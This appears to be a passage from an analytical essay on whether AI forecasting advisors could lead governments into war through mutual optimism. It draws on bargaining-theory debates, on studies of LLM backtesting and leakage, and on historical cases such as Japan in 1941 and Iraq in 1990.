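In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested several models on the first days of the war in Iran, which began after the models' training had ended. At 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, the researchers gave the models only the news published up to then and asked 42 questions in all with checkable answers. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many parties. Before the first strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash took reports of progress at the Geneva talks as a sign that Washington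 might hold back, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the military build-up had gone too far for that. The models first predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, then shifted towards predicting a long war of attrition.

The 42 questions all concern the same war, so one misjudgment about Iran could make many answers wrong. None of the questions asked who would win, so the study does not give a government even one case for measuring how often its advisor names the right winner.

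### Partial checks

A check can be useful without measuring the advisor's true reliability, r. In the illustration, lowering perceived reliability from 90% to 60% prevents every war, whatever r is. It is easier to show that an advisor is unreliable than that it is reliable, because an advisor that fails at easier tasks is unlikely to succeed at harder ones.

Military exercises are the easiest place to start checking an advisor's accuracy. A staff could ask the advisor to predict whether a brigade will take a town from the soldiers playing the enemy, or how many of the brigade's vehicles will break down on the way, and check the predictions within days. This would test the advisor's predictions about its own army and could reveal whether inflated readiness reports had skewed them. It would be a much weaker test of predictions about the real enemy, which has its own weapons and habits and does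 not follow the exercise's rules.

Forecasts of individual battles would be easier to check. A long war contains hundreds of engagements, so an advisor could build up a record in months, and a government could start by checking its forecasts of battles in wars between other states. But battles in the same war are not independent cases, and winning them may not win the war. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military strength.

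Past disputes can supply a minimum standard for judging an advisor. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) found that the usual measure of relative military power was barely better than guessing at predicting how militarised disputes ended. A machine-learning score built from the same data did about ten times better. A government could reasonably distrust any advisor that failed to beat that score. However, many militarised disputes stop short of war, so beating the score would not show that an advisor can predict who would win a war.

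Testing an advisor on past wars is unreliable because it may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. A current model, for example, has read how the First World War ended. Limiting its online searches to old documents is not enough, because search rankings can still reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began.

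Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a backtest. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate that a model which moves its forecast halfway towards the remembered outcome removes 75% of its squared error. In their analysis, the distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and that later writers covered in detail. The fall of France fits that description, and a government would most want to test its advisor on surprising wars.

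Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate memory from skill. Researchers usually compare a model's scores on events before and after its training ended. Four out of five leading models failed that check on questions whose answers could not have been in their training data, because models have more information about the period closest to their training. Separating memory from skill requires outside information, such as a comparison with a model whose training stopped before the events in question. This works for benchmarks with many dated questions, but wars are too rare to supply that many.

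A more radical solution is to train a model only on text written before the war. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on English texts from 1700 to 1913, so a researcher could ask it who would win the First World War. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists another family of historical models, Ranke-4B, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Comparing them could show how forecasts change as a war approaches. But it is difficult to keep later information out of the training data. Luo and colleagues report that a different model, with an intended cut-off of 1930, correctly named the American president in 1936.

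These models are also weak. On a set of easy science questions, the 1913 model scored 43%, while a smaller modern one scored 77%. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones at writing free-form answers. A good forecast of 1914 from such a model would show that the books and records of the time held useful clues about the outcome, but not how often a far larger advisor, working from secret files, names the right winner today.

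## Whether two advised rivals can both go on expecting to win

When a leader's advisor predicts victory but the rival is also ready to fight, the rival probably expects to do well, perhaps because its own advisor has predicted victory too. A sensible leader would then wonder which advisor is wrong. Fey and Ramsay used this reasoning in the most serious objection to mutual optimism as an explanation for war. They proved that, under certain conditions, two rational leaders who can see that they are about to fight cannot both go on believing that war will benefit them.

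### A bet that nobody should take

Fey and Ramsay introduce the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. They can then bet on who rolled the higher number. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a fee of less than a sixth of the stake. If either refuses, there is no bet and no fee.

If Alice thinks only about her own die, she should bet when she rolls a 4, 5 or 6. With a 4, for example, she would beat three of Bob's six possible numbers and lose to two. But Bob will agree to the bet only if he has at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can at best tie and she should refuse. Bob can work this out and will refuse with a 4 as well. Now only 5s and 6s are left, so a 5 can only tie or lose. Once both refuse with a 5, the only possible bet is between two 6s, which would tie and cost both players the fee. So neither should ever bet, even with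 a 6.

In a crisis, a government with good news from secret reports about troops or allies should realise that a rival willing to fight probably has good news too.

The reasoning is related to a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior beliefs, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Economists later showed that two such people cannot both knowingly expect to gain from trading a risky asset, since each should ask why the other wants to trade. In Fey and Ramsay's version, the result holds if both governments know a war is about to start, even if they never tell each other their estimates.

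### The steps of the proof

Fey and Ramsay assume that:

- the governments have a common prior, so they disagree only because they have different information
- each draws every valid conclusion from what it knows
- war costs both sides something
- war happens only if both sides stand firm, and either can choose a settlement instead
- the terms of the settlement may depend on the two sides' strength but not on how they behaved in the crisis
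- both sides know when war is about to begin.

Suppose the settlement would give A a share sA of the prize and B a share sB, which add up to 1. Now consider all the situations in which the two sides end up fighting. In each one, A's information must make fighting look at least as good as settling, so A expects pA − cA to be at least sA. If this holds for every report that A might have received in those situations, it also holds on average across them. The same is true of B. Adding the two averages gives:

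pA + pB ≥ sA + sB + cA + cB

One side or the other must win, so the true chances add up to 1 in every situation, and so do the shares. The inequality then reduces to 1 ≥ 1 + cA + cB, which is impossible if war costs anything, so the two sides never fight.

The common prior matters because it makes A and B use the same weights when they average pA and pB. If each side gives the situations that favour it more weight than its rival does, the two averages can add up to more than 1 without contradiction.

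Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore bad news or fail to see what the absence of a warning means. It can fail if a leader rules out the truth altogether, and an AI advisor could cause this. If the advisor wrongly assures a leader that the enemy has no reserves, and the leader treats this as certain, the leader will dismiss the enemy's confidence as foolish instead of treating it as evidence.

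### Whether one side can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar object to Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either side can impose a settlement on the other. They give an example with no uncertainty. Each side has an even chance of winning and would lose a quarter of the prize's value by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives A 0.8 of the prize and B 0.2, so B would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's model there is still no war, because A can choose the settlement and B has to accept it. A real government in B's position would attack or demand more. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that the model rules out war by letting one side impose peace on another that prefers war, whatever the two sides believe.

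Fey and Ramsay also described their result in terms of a hot line. If two countries know they are about to fight and can still talk, at least one will want to call with an offer that the other will accept. Slantchev and Tarar modelled a version of this in which a state that likes the status quo can always reopen talks before the fighting starts. That state never concedes anything. It calls again each time its rival chooses war, and the status quo lasts forever. Slantchev and Tarar call this outcome silly and think real crises have deadlines after which a call comes too late.

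In Slantchev and Tarar's account, optimism leads to war when a state knowingly risks it for better terms, as in the earlier example of a final offer to a rival of unknown strength. Fey and Ramsay reply that this isn't mutual optimism, because once the rival rejects the low offer, the state knows it faces a strong rival and would like to offer more. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this objection depends on the rival having only two possible levels of strength.

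Suppose instead that B is equally likely to have a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning. B knows its chance but A does not, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. B will therefore accept a settlement that gives it at least 15%, 40% or 65% of the prize, depending on its strength.

| A's offer to B | Average value to A at first | Average value to A after B has refused 0.15 |
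|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.47 | – |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A does best to start with the lowest offer. If B refuses, A learns that B is not weak and becomes less optimistic, but A still does better to offer 0.4 and risk war than to guarantee peace by offering 0.65. A second refusal would remove all doubt about B's strength, but the war may have begun by then.

Slantchev and Tarar also argue that a crisis differs from a bet because a weak government can gain by posing as a strong one, while someone who has rolled a 1 gains nothing by offering to bet. A leader who sees an enemy mobilise therefore can't tell whether the enemy expects to win or is bluffing. To be convincing, the enemy has to do something a bluffer would avoid, which usually means running a real risk of war.

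The possibility of bluffing seems to me the more damaging objection to the hope that leaders will correct each other's optimism, because a leader who suspects a bluff can reasonably keep most of their confidence.

### Whether optimism is necessary or sufficient for war

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) drop the assumption that war needs both sides' consent. They conclude that mutual optimism explains war no better when either side can start one. They prove that mutual optimism is never necessary for war in such models, because if war ever occurs, it must sometimes occur without mutual optimism. They also show by example that mutual optimism need not be sufficient for war.

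Their example involves a new weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each state has the weapon, only a defence against it, or neither. A state with the weapon has a 90% chance of beating a state with neither, but only a 30% chance of beating one with the defence. In every other pairing, the two sides are equally likely to win. Each state knows what it has and thinks its rival is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. The status quo divides the prize equally, and war costs each side less than a fifteenth of it.

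A state with the weapon and a state with only the defence each put their chance of winning at about 57%, the average over their three possible rivals. Two states with only the defence are therefore mutually optimistic, since their estimates add up to 113%, but they stay at peace. Each reasons that its choice matters only if the rival isn't going to attack anyway. A rival with the weapon would attack, so a rival that isn't going to attack must have only the defence or nothing, and the state has an even chance of winning against either.

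A state with the weapon, by contrast, attacks a state that has neither. The victim puts its own chance of winning at only 37%, so the two estimates add up to about 93% and the war happens without mutual optimism.

The example does not show that mutual optimism is harmless. Four of its nine equally likely pairings of states are mutually optimistic, and three of those four end in war, compared with two of the other five. Smoking causes many cases of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it, and mutual optimism could likewise contribute to war. Fey and Ramsay could reply that the weapon explains the pattern, because war occurs whenever at least one side has it. They compare mutual optimism to two students sharing an office with the light on. Either student could have switched it on alone, so the light does not require both.

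Fey and Ramsay prove that when the peaceful alternative is fixed, there is some risk of war if one side could have information that makes it prefer fighting. An inflated estimate from one side's AI advisor might therefore be enough to create that risk. If the two sides can bargain, the other side can sometimes offer the optimistic side enough to keep it from fighting, but it has to know how much that is.

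Part of the dispute is about definitions. Slantchev and Tarar call the state making the offer optimistic exactly when it is confident enough to make a risky offer. Fey and Ramsay object, with some justification, that this makes the link between optimism and war true by definition. They also show that if both sides have private information and bargain over the terms, mutual optimism is unnecessary for war, insufficient for it, or both. But both pairs of researchers accept that private information can lead to war, and expect a rational leader to learn from what a rival does.

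### Leaders who start from different beliefs

Some leaders may not draw the right conclusion from a rival's strength. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes leaders who know how strong their rivals might be and their own average chance of winning, but fail to connect the two. In one version, each state is rich or poor with equal probability, and the winner of a war takes everything.

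Suppose a rich state has 100 units and a poor one has none. A rich state faces a rival that is equally likely to be rich or poor. It has an even chance of beating a rich rival and a 90% chance of beating a poor one. Winning costs 5 units, and the loser keeps nothing. A rich state that reasons correctly expects war to leave it with 91.5 units on average, so it prefers peace. A naive one multiplies its average chance of winning (70%) by the average amount it would hold after winning (145) and gets 101.5, so it prefers war. It overlooks that the rivals with more to take are also harder to beat. Its estimate of its chances is right, so this is not mutual optimism in the strict sense, but it blocks a settlement in much the same way.

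Leaders can also disagree without making a mistake in reasoning, if they have different priors. *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (Smith and Stam, 2006) defends an earlier model in which two nations start with different beliefs about which of them would eventually win. In that model, learning that its rival is confident need not change a nation's beliefs, because it already expected the rival to be wrong.

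Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accept that a model in which leaders have different priors is mathematically consistent, but reject Smith and Stam's case for giving up common priors. In their 2007 article, they show that for any such model, there is another in which leaders face the same choices but share a prior and process information badly. Fey and Ramsay prefer to assume bad processing because different priors leave the source of the disagreement unexplained.

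Beliefs about AI advisors are one possible source of mutual optimism. Two governments could agree on everything they know of each other's armies and still start with different beliefs about whose advisor is better.

### Two advisors that both promise victory

Suppose two states are evenly matched, each has an advisor that predicts its own side will win, and each leader learns what the rival's advisor predicted. If both leaders think the advisors are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the predictions cancel out. Each leader returns to estimating a 50% chance of victory, whether they think the advisors are right 60% or 90% of the time.

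Suppose each leader starts with even odds of winning and thinks their own advisor is right 90% of the time and the rival's only 60%. Their own advisor's prediction of victory multiplies those odds by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), and the rival advisor's opposite prediction divides them by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). The resulting odds are 6 to 1, so each leader still sees an 85.7% chance of winning, only slightly below 90%. The two estimates add up to about 171%, so a settlement is possible only if the war's combined costs are at least 71% of the prize's value.

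| Leader's view of own advisor | Leader's view of rival's advisor | Each leader's estimate after the disagreement | Combined costs needed for a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Right 90% of the time | 50% | None |
| 90% | 85% | 61% | 23% of the prize |
| 90% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 86% | 71% |
| 70% | 60% | 61% | 22% |

Two leaders can fail to reach a settlement even if each rates their own advisor only slightly above the rival's. If the combined costs of war are a fifth of the prize, ratings of 90% for their own advisor and 85% for the rival's are enough to rule out a settlement.

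A settlement is possible even when one advisor is better than the other. If both leaders agreed that A's advisor was right 90% of the time and B's 60%, A would put its chance of winning at 86% and B would put its own at 14%, which add up to 100%. A settlement becomes harder when each leader thinks their own advisor is the better one.

Fey and Ramsay's proof assumes that both leaders have the same priors, so it does not apply to leaders with different priors about the advisors. B's willingness to fight should make A's leader less optimistic, but it has little effect because A's leader already attributes it to B's trust in a bad advisor. B's leader explains A's confidence in the same way. This result comes from a calculation, and no experiment has shown that heads of government would reason like this.

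### When belief in a better advisor is reasonable

Two leaders can both have good reason to think they have the better advisor, though at most one can be right. Suppose that any advisor is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time), and that each leader knows how good their own advisor is but not their rival's. If both advisors are good and each predicts victory for its own side, each leader expects the rival's advisor to be right 75% of the time. Weighing that against their own advisor's 90%, each leader puts their own chance of winning at 75%.

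This optimism should not last if the rival acts on its true estimate of winning. A leader with a poor advisor would put their chance at only 33% after learning of the disagreement, and so would accept an even split. A rival that insists on fighting must therefore have a good advisor too, and each leader's estimate should fall back to 50%, as in the dice example.

Bluffing weakens this correction. If rivals with poor advisors bluffed half the time by acting ready to fight, a leader with a good advisor would lower their estimated chance of winning only from 75% to 69%. Two such leaders would still settle only if the combined costs of war were at least 38% of the prize.

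Some reasons for preferring one's own advisor should carry no weight at all, because the rival could give the same reason. A leader may trust an advisor because it has read the government's secret files, but the rival's advisor has read the rival's files. Years of satisfactory service are a poor reason too if the rival's advisor has served just as well. A better reason would be one that the rival would accept if it saw the evidence. For example, A might have satellites that photograph both armies every day, while B has none. (Whether governments could let their advisors share such evidence is a separate question.)

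Better information does not guarantee a better forecast of who would win. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon writes that AI might improve military planners' models and simulations, but he thinks it will be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts are better or highly misleading.

A leader who has no evidence that one advisor is better at predicting who wins wars would do better to assume that the two are about equally reliable. If the advisors contradict each other, the leader should then go back to the odds he or she would have given before hearing either.

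### Nuclear weapons and the costs of war

If two sides expect a war to be costly enough, there can still be a settlement both would accept, however optimistic they are about winning. Their estimates of their own chances of winning cannot add up to more than 200%, so the bargaining range cannot disappear if they expect the war's combined costs to at least equal the value of the prize. A nuclear war would easily meet that condition in almost any dispute.

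Advanced AI would change this if it made a nuclear-armed rival safe to attack. Fearon thinks this is unlikely for any system, from current models to hypothetical ones far more intelligent than people. The attacker would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

For a first strike to succeed, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

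Perfect defence looks no easier, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a state that feared a missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country. Russia seems to have worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon compares a crisis without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country losing a conventional war can still raise that risk for both sides, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as the balance of forces. North Korea, for example, has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

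The bargaining model implies, though Fearon does not put it this way, that optimism would have to be extreme to block a settlement between nuclear powers. Suppose a conventional war between them has a 5% chance of becoming nuclear, and a nuclear war would cost each side 20 times the value of the prize. The nuclear risk alone then adds the full value of the prize to each side's expected costs. Even if both leaders were certain of victory, there would still be a settlement that both preferred to war.

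But an advisor can also be too optimistic about the risk of nuclear war. If each leader believes that the risk is 0.5% instead of 5%, the risk adds only 0.1 to each side's expected costs. Ignoring the other costs of fighting, a settlement would then be ruled out if the two leaders' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 120%. Leaders could also be mutually optimistic about the auction itself, if each expected the other to back down first.

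Fearon thinks AI might make leaders more cautious by helping both sides break into each other's military computer systems. Neither side could then be sure that its own weapons and communications would work. That should reduce confidence in any complicated operation, and he thinks it could be a mild force for peace. The effect could reverse if one side became much better than the other at breaking in and at protecting its own systems.

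In another chapter of the same collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller writes about preventive attacks, in which a state tries to stop or slow a rival's progress towards advanced AI. He argues that the danger depends less on how fast AI is advancing than on what leaders believe and expect. A state could attack because it wrongly thinks its rival will soon be invincible. Such an attack would stem from fear of a future shift in power, which is a commitment problem, but the attacker would also need to believe that the attack was worth its risks.

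Such attacks need not look like the start of a nuclear war. Mueller lists sabotage, assassination and cyberattacks as well as missile strikes, and points out that some of these require very little of the attacker. A government may think such an attack worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of success. Threats of retaliation may also fail to deter a government that expects to go undiscovered. A leader whose advisor underestimated the chance of discovery could therefore attack a nuclear-armed rival and expect to suffer little for it.

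## Whether weaker sides would still start wars they are likely to lose

In the bargaining model, a weak state that knows its position accepts worse terms instead of fighting, so weakness alone does not cause war. If both sides know that one has a 20% chance of winning, and war would cost each of them 10% of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives the weaker side between 10% and 30% of the prize to war. If the chance is 15%, those limits drop to 5% and 25%, but the range is just as wide.

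### A false promise of victory

An advisor can give a weak state a reason to fight. Suppose the weaker side holds a fifth of the prize, and its leader puts the odds of winning a war at 1 to 4. Its advisor then predicts that it would win. If the leader believes the advisor is right 90% of the time, he or she multiplies those odds by 9, which gives a 69% chance of winning. If the leader believes it is right only 60% of the time, the multiplier is 1.5, which gives 27%.

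If the weaker side puts its chance of winning at 69%, war looks worth 0.59 to it, almost three times the fifth it holds. The stronger side puts its chance at 80% and will concede no more than 0.3, so the weaker side attacks. War looks worth only 0.17 if the weaker side's estimate is 27%, and it does better to keep what it has. The two sides can still settle unless the weaker side's leader believes the advisor is right more than about 73% of the time.

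If the advisor really is right 90% of the time, the leader is making no mistake, because sides with a 20% chance of winning before the advice would win 69% of the wars in which the advisor predicted victory. If it is right only 60% of the time, they would win 27% of those wars. The less accurate advisor would also predict victory for these sides more often, 44% of the time compared with 26%.

Very weak states are harder to mislead. If an advisor that a state thought 90% reliable predicted victory, a state with a 2% chance of winning would raise its estimate to only 16%, and a settlement would still be possible.

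The simulation by Johnson and colleagues suggests that overconfidence matters most for weaker sides. Its unbiased states attacked only when the odds favoured them, so the extra wars that overconfident states started were against stronger opponents. But this result follows from the rule the researchers chose for when states attack, and real states sometimes attack when they know the odds are poor.

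### Why weaker states have attacked

*Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), by the political scientist T. V. Paul, examines attacks by weaker states on stronger ones. Malin's review notes that its six main cases come from the twentieth century and include Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Some weaker attackers won, as Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece did against Turkey in 1912 with a smaller combined force.

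A state that would lose a full-scale war may still attack to achieve a much smaller goal. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) describes how Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, prepared to attack Israeli forces in Sinai in 1973. Sadat had declared 1971 "the year of decision" but held back, largely because the Soviet Union had not delivered promised weapons. By 1973 Egypt had new missiles and aircraft, enough for a short war with limited aims. Its army was in serious trouble by the ceasefire, but Egypt recovered Sinai through the 1979 peace treaty.

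A leader like Sadat could believe an advisor's forecast of defeat in a full-scale war and still reasonably attack. If the chance of winning such a war is 20%, but the chance of seizing a strip of land and holding it until the great powers impose a ceasefire is 60%, the second figure matters more to the leader, provided the enemy lets the war stay small. Pakistan gambled in 1965 that the fighting would stay within Kashmir, but India responded by attacking across the international border towards Lahore.

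A weaker state that cares more about the prize will also hold out for more, and may outlast a stronger enemy that has less at stake. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big powers lose small wars because their survival is not in danger and their public tires of the fighting. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain, for example, persuaded itself that India's safety depended on defeating two small republics in southern Africa.

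Allies can make an attack look safer. Britain's 1902 treaty with Japan promised British help if another power joined Russia against Japan, so Japanese leaders could expect to fight Russia alone. They also thought British support would not last. Paul argues that a state backed by a great power may hurry to attack before that backing lapses. Allies can also prevent attacks, as in 1962, when President Kennedy's strong opposition kept Pakistan from attacking India in Kashmir.

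In most of Paul's cases, the weaker side feared that its position would get worse, which is a commitment problem. In 1904 Japan expected Russia to have at least 12 modern battleships in the Pacific within a year, against Japan's seven. In 1965 Pakistan's leaders saw that India was halfway through a five-year programme to build an army of 825,000 and an air force of 45 squadrons. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the foreign minister, said that once India's new arms factories reached full production, India "would have been too strong to be beaten".

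Paul chose his cases to illustrate the argument, and he does not count the weaker states that felt the same pressure and stayed at peace. His best evidence comes from comparing the same state at different times. Many Japanese leaders wanted to attack Russia in 1895 and 1902, and Egypt planned a war for 1971, but both waited until they had the weapons. However, a leader who has already decided to fight may say it is "now or never" to win over doubters, so such statements do not prove that time pressure caused the decision.

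### How often weaker sides win

Arreguín-Toft studied about 170 wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them, and won more often in later periods. He measured power by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states have commitments elsewhere. By this measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam in 1965.

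He explains this by the strategies the two sides used. A direct strategy tries to destroy or block the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one tries to break the enemy's will, as guerrillas do when they avoid battle and wear an army down. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy. When the strategies differed, the weaker side won 63%, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 when they matched.

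But his figures imply that the strategies differed in only about 22 of the wars. Weaker sides won about 14 of those and about 35 of the others, so most of their victories came in wars they should have lost according to his theory. Something besides the choice of strategy must often have helped them.

The figure of nearly 30% is also a poor guide to the prospects of a weaker state considering an attack. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. He also treated the stronger side as the attacker throughout, although he acknowledges that it wasn't always. This matters because a defender can win by surviving until the enemy goes home, whereas an attacker usually has to take something and keep it. Paul had found 20 wars that weaker sides started between 394 BC and 1993, and only 11 of them are in Arreguín-Toft's data.

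Patricia Sullivan's work on war aims, which *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) cites alongside Arreguín-Toft's, suggests that the attacker's position is even worse. She argues that powerful states tend to fail when success depends on the enemy's cooperation, such as making a population accept a government, and do better when force alone can achieve the aim. Driving an army out of land it has just seized usually requires only force.

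An advisor that applied the 30% figure to a planned invasion would therefore probably be too optimistic. It could also be too pessimistic about a guerrilla movement's chances if it counted soldiers and tanks but ignored how the movement would fight.

### Japan's forecast of defeat in 1941

In December 1941 Japan attacked the United States, although its own analysts expected Japan to lose. The government had set up the Total War Research Institute in 1940, bringing together officials, military officers, economists and industrial planners. In August 1941 they played out the next two years as a game, taking the roles of Japan's army, navy and cabinet and of the other powers. *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War*, a translated account of the exercise, calls Japan "Blue Country" and lists the decisions of its imaginary cabinet.

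Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a post on a history blog, summarises the Institute's conclusions. Japan could expect early victories, especially at sea. It would then run short of oil and raw materials, replace its losses more slowly than the United States, and gradually exhaust its economy as its merchant shipping dwindled. Japan would lose within several years unless the Americans agreed to negotiate early, which the Institute thought unlikely. The war went much as the Institute had forecast.

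Other analysts agreed. After the Soviet army defeated Japanese forces at Nomonhan in 1939, the Army Ministry formed a group of economists under Lieutenant Colonel Jirō Akimaru. Makino writes in *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論* (on the conclusions of the group's research) that its task was to find the weakest points in enemy economies and work out how long Japan's own could last. In *Reflection by Prime Minister*, an October 2025 statement, Japanese Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said that both bodies predicted inevitable defeat.

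Accounts differ on when leaders heard the Institute's forecast. *Momentum to War* says the Institute presented it throughout September, while the same blog's *October 1941* (2026) describes a formal presentation to senior officials in October. Participants recalled briefing the cabinet in late August. They said Hideki Tojo, then army minister and soon to be prime minister, replied that this was only a desk exercise, that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either, and that wars depend on things nobody foresees. They were recalling this long afterwards, so the wording may not be exact, but leaders apparently had the forecast at least several weeks before the attack.

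Japan's leaders had reason to expect defeat before they attacked the United States in 1941. At a conference before the emperor on 6 September, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, conceded that Japan could not defeat the United States militarily. According to Friar Musings, he compared the war to a radical operation with a 30% chance of saving a dying patient. In October another admiral warned that Japan would have no merchant shipping left if the war reached a third year. Isoroku Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, sent word that Japan had little chance and should not fight. The historian Eri Hotta argues in *Japan 1941* that the leaders largely understood they were almost certain to lose.

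Disbelief therefore explains only part of why Japan's leaders set the forecast aside. The Institute had little standing. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, an account of Japan's pre-war strategy, it supplied studies and did not advise the government. Ishiba's statement also blames the constitution, under which the prime minister could not command the other ministers and the armed forces answered to no civilian. Over about 15 years, ultranationalists and young officers had assassinated many politicians, including three sitting prime ministers, which discouraged open criticism of the military. Many leaders who doubted that Japan could win kept quiet in council, a point Kingston also makes in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Hotta's book.

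Time pressure also gave Japan a reason to fight despite the forecast. The United States had imposed an oil embargo after Japan occupied southern Indochina in July, and was about to add 17 battleships and 12 aircraft carriers to its fleet. Nagano told colleagues that month that Japan had a chance of victory now but would find the Americans difficult to cope with by the second half of 1942. He later argued that Japan would be destroyed even if it did not fight, and would lose its soul as well. *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi, 2025) explains the army's choice with prospect theory, which holds that people will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

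The leaders were more optimistic about how the war might end. Minato (2000), in *第2次大戦の日本の行動* (on Japan's conduct in the war), summarises a plan based on the view that Japan could not outlast Britain and America but could fight them on equal terms for two years. The planners assumed that if Japan won the opening battles, racial tensions and anti-war feeling would soon lead the Americans to offer peace. They thought a Soviet collapse or a German landing in Britain would provide another chance for peace. Minato notes that they did not allow for the collapse of Japan's own allies. Matsumoto, in *「決戦」と「講和」* (on decisive battle and peace), adds that the leaders had in mind the war with Russia, which ended in a negotiated treaty in 1905.

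A more accurate advisor would probably have changed little if it had only told Japan's leaders that they would lose a long war, which they had already heard from several sources. They needed better forecasts of Germany's war and of America's willingness to make peace, since their plan relied on both. Nagano expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union by the end of 1941, but the Soviet army began a major counter-offensive outside Moscow two days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

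A forecast of the chance of success could change a leader's decision if the leader prefers peace to defeat. Suppose the leader values a successful end to the war at 1, defeat at 0 and peace under the embargo at 0.2. The leader would fight at a 30% chance of success but not at 10%. If the leader thinks peace is as bad as defeat, as Nagano nearly did, any chance of success is enough reason to fight. An advisor could then change the decision only by showing that peace is more bearable than the leader thinks.

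### Iraq and the American response in 1990

Iraq was much stronger than Kuwait when it invaded on 2 August 1990. It became the weaker side once the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. Saddam Hussein had misjudged how outside nations would behave, which is one of the items on Blainey's list.

Iraq was deep in debt after its war with Iran, and it accused Kuwait of holding down the price of oil by producing too much. On 25 July Saddam met the American ambassador, April Glaspie. According to the transcript that Iraq later released, she told him that the United States had no opinion on disputes between Arab states, such as Iraq's border disagreement with Kuwait. Critics later said that this sounded like permission to invade, but Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, denied that his government had understood it that way. In the same transcript, Saddam said that American society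 could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He may have expected the United States to be hostile but doubted that it would fight.

Even an excellent advisor would have had trouble telling Saddam Hussein in July 1990 how the United States would respond to an invasion of Kuwait, because American leaders had not yet decided. On the day of the invasion, President George Bush told reporters that he was not discussing intervention. Three days later he declared that the invasion would not stand. A good advisor might still have warned Saddam that seizing all of Kuwait, next to Saudi Arabia's oilfields, ran a serious risk of American intervention.

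By January 1991 the evidence was much clearer. About half a million American troops were in the region, and the United Nations had given Iraq until the 15th to leave Kuwait. Saddam still had some reason to hope that his enemies would falter, because the US Senate had approved the use of force by only 52 votes to 47. Bush worried about this too. Paul describes how General Colin Powell, the top US military officer, argued for containing Iraq and strangling its economy, which might have taken a year or two. Bush replied that he did not think there was time politically. An advisor who correctly predicted that support for the war would fade could still have been wrong to expect this to save Iraq, because the prospect of losing support gave Bush a reason to attack sooner.

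The coalition's ground offensive lasted 100 hours, and about 150 Americans died in action in the whole war. If Saddam had believed a forecast of that result, he would have had a strong reason to withdraw before the deadline. But withdrawal would have left Iraq with its debts, and he may have feared that the humiliation would cost him power. He ruled for another 12 years after losing the war. If he cared mainly about his own survival, an accurate forecast of military defeat might not have persuaded him to withdraw in January. A forecast would have had a better chance of changing his plans the previous July, before the invasion, when he could still have stopped at threats or taken a piece of disputed border territory and bargained over it.

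Saddam also punished people who displeased him, so an AI advisor would probably have had to work from reports that officials wrote to please him.

### When the weaker side also has the worse advisor

A weaker side may rely on a worse advisor than its rival's. Suppose the weaker side's true chance of winning is again 20%, its advisor is right 60% of the time, and the stronger side's advisor is right 90% of the time. Each advisor predicts victory for its own side, their errors are independent, and both leaders know both predictions. The weaker side's conclusion depends on how it rates the two advisors.

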